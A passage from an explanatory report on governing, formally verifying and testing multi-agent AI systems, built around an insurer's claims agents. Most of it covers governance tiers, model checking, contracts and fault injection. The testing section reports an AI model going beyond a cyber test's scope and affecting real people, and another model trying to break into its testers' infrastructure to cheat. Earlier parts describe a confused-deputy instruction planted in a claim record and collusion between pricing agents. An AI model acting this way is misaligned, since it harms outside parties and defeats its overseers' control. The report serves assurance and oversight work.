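NIST is extending its own documents too. SP 800-53 is its catalogue of security and privacy controls, which many organisations already use for other software. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one type of system by selecting controls, modifying them and filling in values. For example, a general control that limits access could become a rule that a payment copy may pay only the claim it is working on.

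NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, last updated in January 2026, proposes separate overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems. The multi-agent entry describes several agents "working in concert" that cooperate and coordinate their actions. This description fits the insurer's seven agents. It fits a repair firm's agent less well, since the firm earns more when the bill is higher, and it doesn't fit a fraudster's agent at all. An overlay that kept this description could therefore leave out the counterparties the insurer has most reason to worry about.

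In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them. It focuses on agents, has a new index of attacks on them, and is open for comment until December 18. A shared vocabulary would help an assessor and an insurer agree on which attacks a test covered, but it doesn't specify how many attacks to try or how many successful ones to tolerate.

On December 9, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to the AI RMF, and asked for public comment. The illustration on the announcement still shows the functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so an insurer that has organised its work around them can probably keep that structure.

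### Who can apply the controls

Reid and colleagues accept part of the case for extending the frameworks. Organisations have long coordinated imperfect people by limiting permissions, separating duties and keeping audit trails, and they can do the same with agents. Other management practices work poorly with agents, because agents can spread an error before anyone can intervene, dozens of copies can share one flaw, and the threat of dismissal does not deter them. Reid and colleagues conclude that the unit of governance should be the system of interacting agents, including the links between them.

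They sort such systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules. In open environments, agents meet without any common authority. The tier depends on where an organisation deploys its agents, not on how capable they are.

Reid and colleagues then examine four practices that become harder to carry out. Attribution means establishing which agents, and which people behind them, caused an outcome. Authorisation ensures that each agent acts with someone's authority. Oversight lets responsible people see what agents are doing and step in. Evaluation establishes whether the system is fit for its purpose, before release and during use.

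The insurer's seven agents fall under singular governance. Renting the model doesn't change this, because Reid and colleagues treat a company and its model supplier as jointly deploying one agent. Even under singular governance, attribution is harder than it looks. To investigate the double payment, the insurer needs logs that distinguish between the four payment copies, and even a perfect log would show only that two copies each followed their rule. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, where harm comes from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. The remedy is to decide beforehand who is accountable for the outcome, as the insurer did when it named an owner for each link.

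Authorisation can also fail inside the company. Suppose the intake agent, which is not authorised to make payments, writes "urgent, settle today" in a claim record, and a payment copy treats this as an instruction to pay. Security engineers call the payment copy a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of an agent that lacks it. The insurer can prevent this by having ordinary software check for a valid approval immediately before every transfer. It can add this check, like nearly every control at this tier, without anyone else's consent.

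Suppose the insurer joins an online exchange where repair firms' agents quote for and accept jobs. Every member signs the exchange's rules, which makes this federated governance. The insurer's assessment agent sends a record with the field "authorised: 8,000", meaning the most the insurer will pay. One repair firm's agent reads it as an order for 8,000 dollars of work and books two subcontractors. The record passes every format check because both agents use the same field. Only a definition of "authorised" that binds both companies would have prevented the mistake, and the insurer cannot impose one alone.

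An organisation can't reverse its agent's mistake alone when the deal is with another organisation. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lowers its buying agent's limit from 20,000 to 10,000 dollars during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. If the seller were another department of the same company, a manager could cancel the order. Because the seller is a separate organisation, the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer is still responsible for better permission checks, but the marketplace has to provide any cooling-off period.

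*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The insurer's own agents mostly risk miscoordination, but the repair firms' agents, whose interests differ from the insurer's, have a reason to collude on high prices. They may not need to communicate to do so. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, and the repair market may behave differently. But if a repair firm normally earned 200 dollars on a job, an equal rise would add 72 dollars to the bill, or 36,000 dollars a day over 500 jobs. All of the insurer's agents could still pass their tests while this happened. The operator of the exchange is in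 the best position to notice, because it sees all the quotes.

The customer's AI assistant belongs to the open tier if the customer has not agreed to any rules about its use. Reid and colleagues describe several dangers at this tier, including Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. A fraudster with 90 agents could file small claims under 90 names and have some of the agents pose as neighbours who confirm the same storm damage. The insurer can demand proof of identity from its policyholders, but it cannot find out who runs every agent that provides a quote, a photograph or a witness statement.

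One insurer can thus operate in all three tiers on the same day, and each practice loses some of its reach at each boundary:

| Practice | The insurer's seven agents | Repair firms' agents on the exchange | Unknown customer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Logs every action by every copy | Needs the firm's signed records to complete the chain | May never learn who runs the agent |
| Authorisation | Checks approval before each transfer and can stop any agent | Can limit its own commitments; needs the exchange for cancellation periods | Can only refuse, delay or restrict requests |
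| Oversight | Staff can inspect all messages, if they have time | Sees its own side; the exchange can watch the whole market | No one sees the whole population |
| Evaluation | Can assemble and test the complete system | Needs other members to join a shared test | Can test only against counterparties that it invents |

A supporter of extension could rightly answer that contracts, signed records and cancellation periods are hardly new. The two sides disagree less about the tools than about who has to use them. There is also evidence that ordinary work on individual agents helps. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the early errors, so improving the planner would have helped the whole team.

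But the OCC's examiners look at one bank at a time, and a risk register belongs to one organisation. An insurer could follow all sixteen components of the guide and still not know how repair firms set their prices. The tiers are more useful for that problem because they identify the exchange as the party that has to act, but they are less useful for deciding whether a control is strong enough. Reid and colleagues list possible controls without prescribing any, and leave each organisation to weigh cost against risk.

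For certification, the most practical use of the tiers may be to set the boundary of what an assessor examines. The operating envelope in a certificate for the seven agents could require every quote to arrive through the exchange, in a fixed format, from a member who has signed the exchange's rules. If the insurer then starts accepting quotes by email from anyone, it is operating outside the envelope, even though none of its own agents has changed.

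### Activities that nobody can list

A conventional risk assessment begins with a list of what the system will do. Reid and colleagues point out that no one can write such a list for a general-purpose agent, because the agent works out its own steps. They report that many agent systems never get beyond experiments, because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. The extended frameworks and the tiers both face this problem, because they rely on someone assessing the system before release.

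Suppose the insurer replaces its assessment agent with a general claims agent that has 20 tools, including ones for searching the web, writing to customers, hiring plumbers and requesting photographs. A ten-step task allows 20¹⁰ tool sequences, or about ten trillion, and the agent can also write any text in each message.

Yet even with human claims handlers, the insurer lists the losses it wants to prevent, as in STPA, rather than everything a handler might do. It can prevent a second payment on one claim without predicting every way it could happen, because each one ends in a bank transfer that ordinary software can block. The objection is much stronger for harm done in free text. If the worker tells a customer that a policy excludes burst pipes when it covers them, the customer may never file the claim. There is no transfer to block, and a simple rule cannot distinguish the false sentence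 from a true one.

The usual response is to narrow the agents' scope until a list becomes possible, which means they are no longer general-purpose. The insurer could cut the worker's tools from 20 to five and restrict its messages to approved templates. Reid and colleagues agree that this makes agents easier to control but much less flexible, and they consider it well suited to large numbers of simple tasks.

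Narrowing also has to cover the combined powers of all the agents. Suppose one agent may update a customer's bank details and another may pay approved claims. An assessor who looks at the agents separately would reasonably accept both permissions, but together they allow a fraudster who deceives the first agent to collect a genuine customer's payment from the second. The insurer could require a day's delay between a change of bank details and any payment, but it will see the need only if someone has examined the two permissions together.

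The insurer could approve each plan before the worker carries it out, instead of approving the agent once. Reid and colleagues raise this possibility, and their discussion of oversight shows why it is difficult. At 5,000 claims a day and three minutes a plan, reviewers would need 250 hours daily, or about 31 people working full time. Repeated requests also wear reviewers down until they approve plans by reflex. If only the 4% of plans with the most serious consequences go to a person, the load falls to ten hours, which two people can manage, but a person or program must first identify those plans correctly.

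Reviewers can measure their own reliability. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known bad cases in the review queue and comparing how many reviewers catch under normal pressure with how many they catch when given enough time. If reviewers stop 80 of 100 planted bad plans, their true catch rate on plans of that kind probably lies between about 71% and 87%. This is useful evidence about the review, but it doesn't show whether the agent will act as planned. An agent revises its plan after every observation, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it chooses its actions.

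The third option is to treat the worker like an apprentice, who starts with small jobs and earns more freedom through a good record. Nobody needs a complete list of activities, because the evidence comes from what the worker does. Reid and colleagues add, however, that accountability has to stay with people, because an AI system cannot answer for its actions or suffer a penalty.

The apprenticeship also takes a long time. To support a serious-error rate of at most one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the insurer needs about 30,000 independent claims without a serious error. At a cautious 50 claims a day, that takes 600 days, during which the supplier will replace the model about six times. At the full 5,000 claims a day, it takes six days, but the insurer exposes all its customers to the risk before it has measured it. The record may also not carry over from small claims to large ones, or from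 a year when few customers use AI assistants to a year when most do.

The insurer should probably use each approach where it is strongest. Software can enforce fixed limits on payments and changes of bank details, people can review the few plans that are costly to undo, and the worker can build up a record on claims where mistakes are cheap and easy to correct. The insurer must still decide how much of that record to keep when the supplier replaces the model. Keeping all of it would mean trusting a new model because of its predecessor's work, but discarding it every quarter would leave the worker with only about 4,500 claims between replacements, at 50 a day, which is too few to ever earn more independence.

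## Mathematical proof and formal verification

The insurer's general claims agent must process about 30,000 claims without a serious error to support an error rate of one in 10,000. A mathematical proof can establish before the first claim arrives that an error never happens. But the proof applies to a written description of the system, which has to cover how the agents react to one another. Agents that each behave well alone can be unsafe together, as happened with two booksellers in 2011.

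### Two harmless rules and a 23-million-dollar book

Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist, noticed two Amazon sellers asking more than a million dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology reference work. Eisen, quoted in Adweek, found that once a day the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

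Either rule is harmless while the other price stays fixed. If bordeebook charges 100 dollars, profnath charges 99.83 and stays there. If profnath charges 100, bordeebook charges 127.06 and stays there. When both rules run, each price feeds into the other. If bordeebook charges b₀ today, its price tomorrow is

b₁ = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × b₀ ≈ 1.268 × b₀

and after t days it is b₀ × 1.268ᵗ. This exceeds any limit once t is large enough, so two bounded rules together produce an unbounded price. At about 27% a day, a book that starts at 134.97 dollars passes 23 million in 51 days. According to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, the price peaked at 23,698,655.93 dollars on April 18, 2011. Someone at profnath then cut its price to 106.23, and bordeebook's rule responded with 134.97.

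Engineers call the product of the multipliers around a loop the loop gain. To see why it must stay below 1, let each seller also add a fixed amount, such as a handling cost. Suppose profnath charges a times bordeebook's price b, plus k, and bordeebook charges c times profnath's price, plus m. After one round, bordeebook's price is

b_new = ac × b + (ck + m)

If ac is below 1, there is a resting price b* = (ck + m) / (1 − ac). Subtracting it from both sides gives b_new − b* = ac × (b − b*), so the distance from the resting price shrinks by the factor ac each round. If ac is 1 or more and the fixed amounts are positive, the price rises forever.

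The insurer could build such a loop without noticing. Suppose its assessment agent estimates each repair at 5% above the average of recent bills, to leave a margin, and the repair firms' agents quote 2% below the insurer's estimate, to win the job. Both rules look cautious, but the loop gain is 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029. If a round takes a month, bills rise by 41% in a year even if the cost of repairs doesn't change. The insurer might miss the increase because no single bill would look as absurd as a 23-million-dollar book.

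### From loop gain to contracts

Neither side can check the loop gain alone, because neither knows the other's multiplier. They can divide the condition between them with contracts, each of which commits a component to behave in a given way as long as stated assumptions about its surroundings hold. The insurer could promise to estimate at most 1.01 times the recent average, assuming that the firms quote at most 0.98 times the estimate. The firms would promise to stay within their limit, assuming that the insurer stays within its own. The loop gain is then at most 0.99, and bills settle.

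If the firms' agents later learn to quote the full estimate, the gain rises to 1.01 and bills start to climb, even though the insurer's agent still meets its side of the contract. Someone therefore has to recheck the gain whenever either side adapts. Some pairs of businesses may find no acceptable contract. Because bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's, profnath would have had to price below 78.7% of bordeebook's price to keep the loop stable.

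A stricter rule works for more than two agents, and each agent can check it alone. Suppose every agent sets its price to a weighted sum of the others' prices plus a fixed amount. If each agent's weights add up to less than 1, the largest distance from the resting prices shrinks every round. A new agent can join safely if its weights also add up to less than 1 and the existing agents' sums stay below 1 when they include their weights on its price. The rule rejects some safe systems. For example, it would forbid bordeebook's multiplier even against a rival with a multiplier of 0.70, where the loop gain is only 0.89.

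A price cap requires no assumptions about other sellers. Eisen observed that neither algorithm had a sanity check on its prices. If profnath had refused to charge more than 500 dollars, bordeebook could not have charged more than about 635. But the prices would still have climbed to those limits and stayed there, so a cap prevents extreme prices but does not ensure that prices are sensible.

All of this depends on knowing the multipliers, and an agent built on a language model has no such multiplier in its code. The insurer could test how the agent's estimates respond to higher bills, but testing a few hundred bills would not prove how the agent responds to the next one, which might be different.

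### Model checking, step by step

Software can find many proofs automatically. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) describes one method, model checking, in which an engineer encodes the system as a set of states with moves between them and the requirement as a logical formula. A program then decides whether the system satisfies the formula. The encoded system is called a formal model and is unrelated to language models.

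For the insurer's double payment, the engineer first lists the states. Each of two payment copies is waiting, has read "unpaid" in the shared memory, or has paid. The memory either contains a payment entry or doesn't. The engineer then lists the moves. A waiting copy may read the memory, a copy that has read "unpaid" may pay, and after a payment the entry eventually appears in the memory.

The requirement is a formula in temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and F means "eventually". The formula

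G ¬(paid₁ ∧ paid₂)

means that it is never the case that both copies have paid. The checker starts with both copies waiting and follows every possible move in every possible order. It soon reaches a violation: copy 1 reads, copy 2 reads, copy 1 pays, copy 2 pays. Such a path is a counterexample, and it shows the engineer exactly what to repair.

If the engineer adds the reservation, each copy can be in one of four states (waiting, holding the reservation, paid or refused), and the reservation can be in one of three (free or held by either copy). That makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations, of which the checker can reach only nine. None of the nine has both copies paid, so the formula holds for every order of events, including orders that might occur once in a million claims.

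A program that never pays anyone also satisfies this formula. The insurer therefore needs a second one, G(approved → F paid), which requires that every approved claim is eventually paid. If the formal model lets a copy crash, the checker finds that copy 1 can reserve a claim and then fail, so the claim is never paid. If the engineer makes each reservation expire after 30 seconds, the checker finds that copy 1 can stall for 31 seconds, copy 2 can reserve and pay the claim, and copy 1 can then resume and pay it again. One solution is for the bank to reject a second transfer with the same claim number. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that adding locks to systems of language-model agents often replaces races with deadlocks, in which agents wait for one another forever.

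The formula can also be wrong. It refers to one claim number, so the proof would still be correct if a burst pipe were given two claim numbers and the insurer paid twice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls this false assurance. It cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, translated plain descriptions into a formal planning language. The output was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in 24.8%. Newer models probably do better, but a grammar check will still miss a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. Certifiers could not simply supply the formulas either, since Fisher and colleagues found that nobody could automatically turn written standards into formal specifications.

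### How the number of states grows

Nine states can be listed on a sheet of paper, but ten agents with 20 states each have 20¹⁰ joint states, or about 10¹³. A checker that examined a million states a second would take four months to visit them all. The insurer's seven agents, with 20 states each, would have 1.28 billion joint states, which the same checker could visit in 21 minutes. Adding an eighth agent would raise that to seven hours.

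Many combinations of states are unreachable, and symbolic checkers handle large sets of states at once instead of listing them one by one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio wrote in 2013 that such tools could handle 10¹⁵ states or more. Shared memory alone can exceed that, since a hundred yes-or-no entries have about 10³⁰ possible contents, without counting the agents. In *Challenges in Composing and Decomposing Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Schmerl, Andersson and colleagues identify the same problem with adaptation, because every configuration has to be combined with every environment it may encounter.

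Questions about strategy are harder still. An insurer might ask whether repair firms' agents could force prices up whatever its own agents did. Dantas and colleagues report that when agents remember everything but cannot see one another's internal state, one standard form of this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. They consider these the realistic conditions for language-model agents, and found that none of the 38 studies reasoned about strategy in this way.

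### Proving the parts against their promises

Assume-guarantee reasoning uses contracts to verify components separately, which avoids building their joint states. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for a component C that guarantees G under assumption A. Suppose the insurer proves that its approval software never approves a sum above the policy limit. It then proves that the payment software never transfers more than the limit, assuming approved sums are within it. Together, the two proofs show that no transfer exceeds the limit, although nobody has examined the two programs as one system.

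If each of ten agents has 20 states and the promises it relies on can be described with four states, checking the agents separately covers 80 combinations per agent, or 800 in total. Checking the joint system would cover about 10¹³. However, it is difficult to find promises that are strong enough for the other agents to rely on and weak enough for each agent to keep.

Agents often depend on each other in a circle. The 2026 work on shielding lets every agent assume that all the others keep their guarantees. This circular reasoning is valid for guarantees that something bad never happens. Each agent must keep its guarantee as long as all the others have kept theirs so far, so no agent can be the first to break one. The reasoning fails for guarantees that something good eventually happens. For example, the assessment agent might guarantee to check a repair firm's address once the fraud-check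 agent has done so, while the fraud-check agent guarantees the reverse. Both agents could then wait forever without breaking their guarantees.

### Proving a property for any number of agents

Parameterised verification checks whether a property holds however many agents there are. Kouvaros and Lomuscio do this with a cutoff, a number of agents such that if the property holds for a system of that size, it holds for every larger one.

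In one example, each robot moves along its own track with a sensor that may be off by one position. It must stop in the goal region, between positions 2 and 4, so it halts when the sensor shows 3 or more. One property states that whenever a robot has halted, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region. The formula refers to two robots at a time, so the cutoff is two. An ordinary checker failed to build the system of 90 robots within an hour. The new tool checked two robots in less than 0.1 seconds, and the result holds for any number of robots.

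The general problem is undecidable, so a cutoff method has to restrict the systems it accepts. In the 2013 method, all agents are identical, and an action either involves one agent and changes only its own state or involves all of them at once. The insurer's payment copies are identical, but a reservation by one copy changes what the other three may do, so the method doesn't cover them. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) extended the approach to agents with different roles and gave cutoff procedures for three classes of interaction. *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)* (2021) notes that most cutoff methods need tuning for each class, and reports no known cutoffs for the systems it studies. It uses a technique other than cutoffs, as does *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised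 Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), which uses logical formulas to reason about an unspecified number of agents.

A short induction proves that the reservation names at most one copy and that only the named copy ever pays. This property holds at the start, when the reservation is free. A copy can reserve only a free claim and can pay only while it is named, so no move can make the property false. The proof does not depend on the number of copies, so the insurer can add a fifth payment copy without repeating it, provided that the new copy also has to go through the reservation.

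### Proving that a failure is rare

Some failures cannot be ruled out but are rare enough to tolerate. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each possible step and calculates how likely the system is to reach a bad state. For example, an insurer might require P≤0.0001 [F double payment], which means that the chance of ever paying a claim twice must be at most one in 10,000.

Take the earlier estimate for payments without a reservation: one claim in 1,000 enters the queue twice, and in 10% of those cases the second copy pays again. Suppose that in another 5% a further fault puts the claim back into the queue, which returns the system to the same state. In the remaining 85% nothing goes wrong. If x is the chance of a double payment from that state, then

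x = 0.10 + 0.05x, so x = 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105

Multiplying by one in 1,000 gives one double payment in 9,500 claims, slightly above the tolerance. The earlier estimate of one in 10,000 left out the repeated faults.

The arithmetic is exact, but the inputs are estimates from logs. If the memory slows down and the 10% becomes 20%, the true rate doubles while the old proof still gives one in 9,500. Dantas and colleagues name only two systems that apply probabilistic model checking to language-model agents, ProbGuard and AgentGuard, and they report no evaluation of ProbGuard with more than one agent.

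### What the platoon proof covered

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) combines several of these ideas and applies them to working software. In a platoon, a human drives the first vehicle and the others follow it automatically, about five metres apart. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which instructs another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the leader approves the request, the joining driver changes lane manually. The vehicle then controls its own speed, and also its steering once it is less than 20 metres from the vehicle in front.

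Each vehicle has a decision-making agent written in a language with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Kamali and colleagues ran a model checker called AJPF on the agent's actual program. One property they checked was that a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes the leader has agreed. The checker tried every combination of incoming messages and perceptions, which took around 12 hours. AJPF was far too slow to check several vehicles and could not handle time.

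A second formal model, built by hand, includes a leader, three followers and clocks, but leaves out the agents' internal reasoning. Uppaal, a checker for timed systems, proved the model's properties in less than three seconds, including that a gap has opened before a vehicle receives permission to join and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

A theorem shows that the properties checked for the single agent and the timing properties both hold for the whole platoon. The single agent was checked in an environment that allows more than the real one. For example, "a message arrives within three seconds" became "a message arrives eventually". Any property that holds in the more permissive environment also holds in the real one. The timing properties don't mention beliefs, so they can be checked separately.

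| Part of the platoon | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Decisions of one vehicle's agent | Proof on the program itself |
| Coordination and timing, leader and three followers | Proof on a hand-built formal model |
| Steering, speed and distance control | Trials in a driving simulator and on outdoor rovers |
| Response to delayed or lost messages | None, because the verified program does not contain it |

The last row is the most worrying because the team left out procedures for dealing with delays, which a platoon would need if it lost contact at motorway speed. The team did so because AJPF could no longer verify any property once those procedures were added.

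The proof also assumed that vehicles always open gaps in time and that the leader handles one request at a time. *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies* (2018) applied formal methods to the controllers that keep vehicles at the right speed and distance. A proof that vehicles always open a gap within 15 seconds would replace the first assumption, but someone would have to show that both proofs describe the same vehicle.

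The lane-change property concerns what the agent believes. If a faulty message makes the agent believe that the leader has agreed, the agent can behave exactly as proved and still signal a lane change into a closed gap. The same kind of error occurred when the payment copy read "unpaid" half a second too late.

### Which part of a language-model system can be verified

A checker could read the platoon agent's plans because programmers had written them as code, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) studies systems with any number of agents that combine neural networks with symbolic rules. Formally verifying the insurer's assessment agent would first require a formula for "reads the policy correctly" that covers every sentence a customer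 might write, and nobody has one.

Most recent work therefore verifies what surrounds the language model. AgentVerify, a system reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, treats the model as an oracle that may return any allowed answer. Such a proof holds whatever the model does, so it remains valid if the model is replaced, but it can't show that any answer is right.

The protocol between agents is easier to verify. In TraceFix, a language model drafts a protocol that specifies which messages each agent may send to which others, and which resources it may lock. A model checker searches for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks or messages left over at the end. If it finds a counterexample, the language model repairs the protocol and the checker runs again.

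Xia and colleagues tested this on 48 tasks with up to seven agents. Thirty protocols passed at the first attempt, and the rest needed at most four repairs. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and no check took longer than a minute. One common error would be hard to find by testing. A coordinating agent stops after receiving the fixed number of messages it expects, but a failed tool makes another agent send its message again, and that message is never received.

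Agents using a verified protocol could still get stuck. They received the protocol as written instructions, and a monitor blocked messages and locks that the protocol didn't include but did not enforce the order of steps. In a comparison on 15 tasks, 31.1% of runs with unverified protocols ended in deadlock or livelock (agents stay busy without making progress), compared with 14.1% of runs with verified protocols. The checker had ruled out deadlock in the protocol, but not livelock, and agents could still take the steps in the wrong order. In the main comparison, stricter enforcement by software that managed every lock and message for the agents reduced deadlock and livelock from 8.8% to 4.5% of runs. But the share of runs that met every objective fell from 81.5% to 44.7%, because agents could not adapt when a tool failed.

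If the workflow is a fixed diagram, a checker can examine it before it runs. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which found that 55% of 18 workflows failed a rule requiring a human to approve certain steps. The insurer could use such a tool to confirm that every path to a transfer above $10,000 requires a person's approval. It would not work for the general claims agent, which chooses its steps as it runs. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) monitors negotiating agents by checking individual messages as they are sent, rather than proving properties over all states.

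Permissions are furthest from the language model. Cedar is a language for writing rules that permit or forbid an action by a party on a resource. The insurer could write a rule that forbids a payment copy from starting a transfer above 10,000 dollars unless a person has approved it. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a validator that checks that a rule refers only to parties, actions and attributes that the application defines. The validator would catch a misspelled attribute, but not a limit of 100,000 dollars written instead of 10,000.

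Cedar also evaluates each request separately, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies as a limitation for agents whose actions depend on what came before. For example, it would allow two transfers of 6,000 dollars on one claim. The insurer can keep a running total in a separate store for the rule to check. But if the store updates half a second late, two copies can both read the old total, which recreates the original race. The permission rule then also needs the proof about reservations.

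### What remains proved after a change

A proof shows that a property holds if the system matches a given description. Changing an agent doesn't invalidate the proof, but the system may no longer match the description. How much the insurer loses depends on the description's assumptions about the part that changed.

| Change | What still holds | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the language model | Limits and reservations that ordinary software enforces | That the agents follow written instructions |
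| A fifth payment copy joins | The reservation proof for any number of copies | Proofs for a fixed number of agents |
| The shared memory fills with wrong precedents | Properties proved for any memory contents | Failure rates estimated from old logs |
| A repair firm's agent changes its pricing | A fixed cap on each payment | The loop gain |
| A customer's assistant starts sending messages | Checks that trust no sender | Contracts that assume known counterparties |

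The insurer can keep a proof valid for longer by assuming less about the shared memory. If the formal model allows the memory to contain anything, drift in its contents cannot invalidate the proof, but the insurer can then prove only properties that hold for every possible memory. "No transfer above the limit" can be one of them, but "no payment for an uncovered garden pipe" cannot, because a memory full of wrong precedents leads the assessment agent to approve such claims.

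Another option is to restrict how a system may adapt. Schmerl and colleagues describe a news website that has to answer requests within two seconds. Its designers could verify one configuration for up to 5,000 requests a second and another for up to 10,000, and let the site switch between them. They would also have to show that the switch happens within one second. This approach suits an insurer that switches between one and four copies of its payment software, but not an assessment agent that learns from every claim, because nobody can list the agent's future configurations. Schmerl and colleagues conclude that such systems also need verification during operation.

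Repeating a proof often takes little computer time. The checks in TraceFix took less than a minute and verifying the platoon agent took half a day, so the insurer could repeat either each quarter. Updating the description takes skilled people longer. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), AI agents propose contracts for each function in a program and a conventional checker verifies them. The checker rejects a contract that the code doesn't satisfy within the range it examines, but a person still has to decide whether the contract expresses what the insurer wants.

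Xia and colleagues also tested the verified protocols with a weaker language model, replacing gpt-5-mini with the smaller gpt-5-nano and leaving the protocols unchanged. Average task completion fell by about 15 percentage points where software enforced at least part of the protocol, and by 30 to 36 points where agents had only instructions or a shared chat room. The monitor rejected 2,350 invalid coordination attempts, up from 1,354. The proofs about the protocols remained valid, so the insurer would have learned of the decline only by running the new agents together.

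## Simulations, system tests and red teaming

A system-level test runs the agents together, set up as they will be in use, to see how they behave as a group. The insurer must repeat the test each time its supplier replaces the model, because its proofs cover reservations and payment limits but not how well the new agents interpret one another's messages. The test examines the real agents rather than a description of them, but only in situations the testers thought to include.

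### Building the test

The insurer first has to decide which parts of the system to include in the test and which to replace with stand-ins. It includes the seven agents, the shared memory, the payment queue and the software that enforces limits, and uses stand-ins for the bank, the customers and the repair firms. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues list four parts of a simulation: an environment that responds to the agents, the agents themselves, the infrastructure through which they communicate, and controls such as access limits. A poorly built test component can hide the failure the insurer is looking for. For example, if the test version of the memory records each payment instantly, no number of runs will reproduce the double payment.

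The boundary also has to contain the agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test design before resuming most of them.

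The insurer's general claims agent can search the web and hire plumbers, so during a test it could send a real plumber to an invented leak. Network rules should route every outgoing message to a stand-in, because an instruction not to contact anyone works only if the agent obeys it. The agent should also have no access to the expected answers. UK AISI describes a cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure.

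The agents inside the boundary should have the same model version, instructions, tools and number of copies as after release. Reid and colleagues warn that anyone who adds a tool or rewords an instruction is in effect testing a different agent. They suggest rewording instructions without changing their meaning to see whether the group's behaviour changes. If replacing "settle promptly" with "settle without delay" doubles the number of wrong payments, the insurer shouldn't put much trust in the better result.

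Language-model agents can respond differently to identical input, so a single run is weak evidence of how they will behave. Reid and colleagues add in their 2026 report that consistent success over repeated trials often matters more than the ability to succeed at all. The tester therefore repeats each run, restoring the agents' shared memory to its starting state every time.

The length of a run matters too, because an agent's behaviour depends on the messages and cases it has accumulated. Thirty runs of one simulated day and one run of thirty days cover the same number of claims. The short runs show how often a freshly started system fails, but only the long run can show whether the misreading of burst garden pipes spreads through the memory. Claims within a run share that memory, so 5,000 claims in one run are not independent trials.

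### Injecting faults and widening exposure

Fault injection lets testers observe a rare failure sooner by deliberately causing the error that can lead to it. If the system doesn't use reservations, the insurer pays twice on about one claim in 10,000, so a test with ordinary claims would need thousands of them to show one double payment. If the tester instead puts every claim into the queue twice, about one in ten should be paid twice.

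Hand-offs between agents are good places to inject faults, because testing a single agent doesn't cover them. Reid and colleagues suggest ambiguous instructions, withheld information, contradictory goals, tools that work intermittently, and an agent that malfunctions. In red teaming, people search for conditions that break the system. Because developers want to meet their deadline, Reid and colleagues recommend that the red team either work independently or be rewarded for genuine stress testing.

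Some of the six failure modes call for special tests. To test for conformity bias, the tester can show the fraud-check agent an invented verdict from the assessment agent and count how often it abandons a correct answer. For monoculture collapse, the tester gives the same forged invoices to each agent separately and checks whether they all miss the same ones. For deficient theory of mind, the tester asks each agent to predict what the others will do, then compares the predictions with what the others did. If the fraud-check agent wrongly predicts that the assessment agent will verify the repair firm's address in 30 of 100 claims, the address may go unchecked in those 30.

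Reid and colleagues divide testing into four stages of increasing exposure: simplified simulations, sandboxed tests under realistic constraints, a limited pilot with real users, and full deployment with monitoring. The insurer might begin with 50 invented claims and then replay last year's claims against the stand-in bank. In the pilot, the agents could handle 50 real claims a day, each for up to 500 dollars, with a person approving every payment. If the results of one stage conflict with those from the previous stage, the insurer should find out why before continuing.

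Close human supervision during a pilot may hide coordination failures that appear once supervision is reduced. The insurer should therefore count the payments that the agents proposed as well as those that people approved.

### What experiments on teams of agents have found

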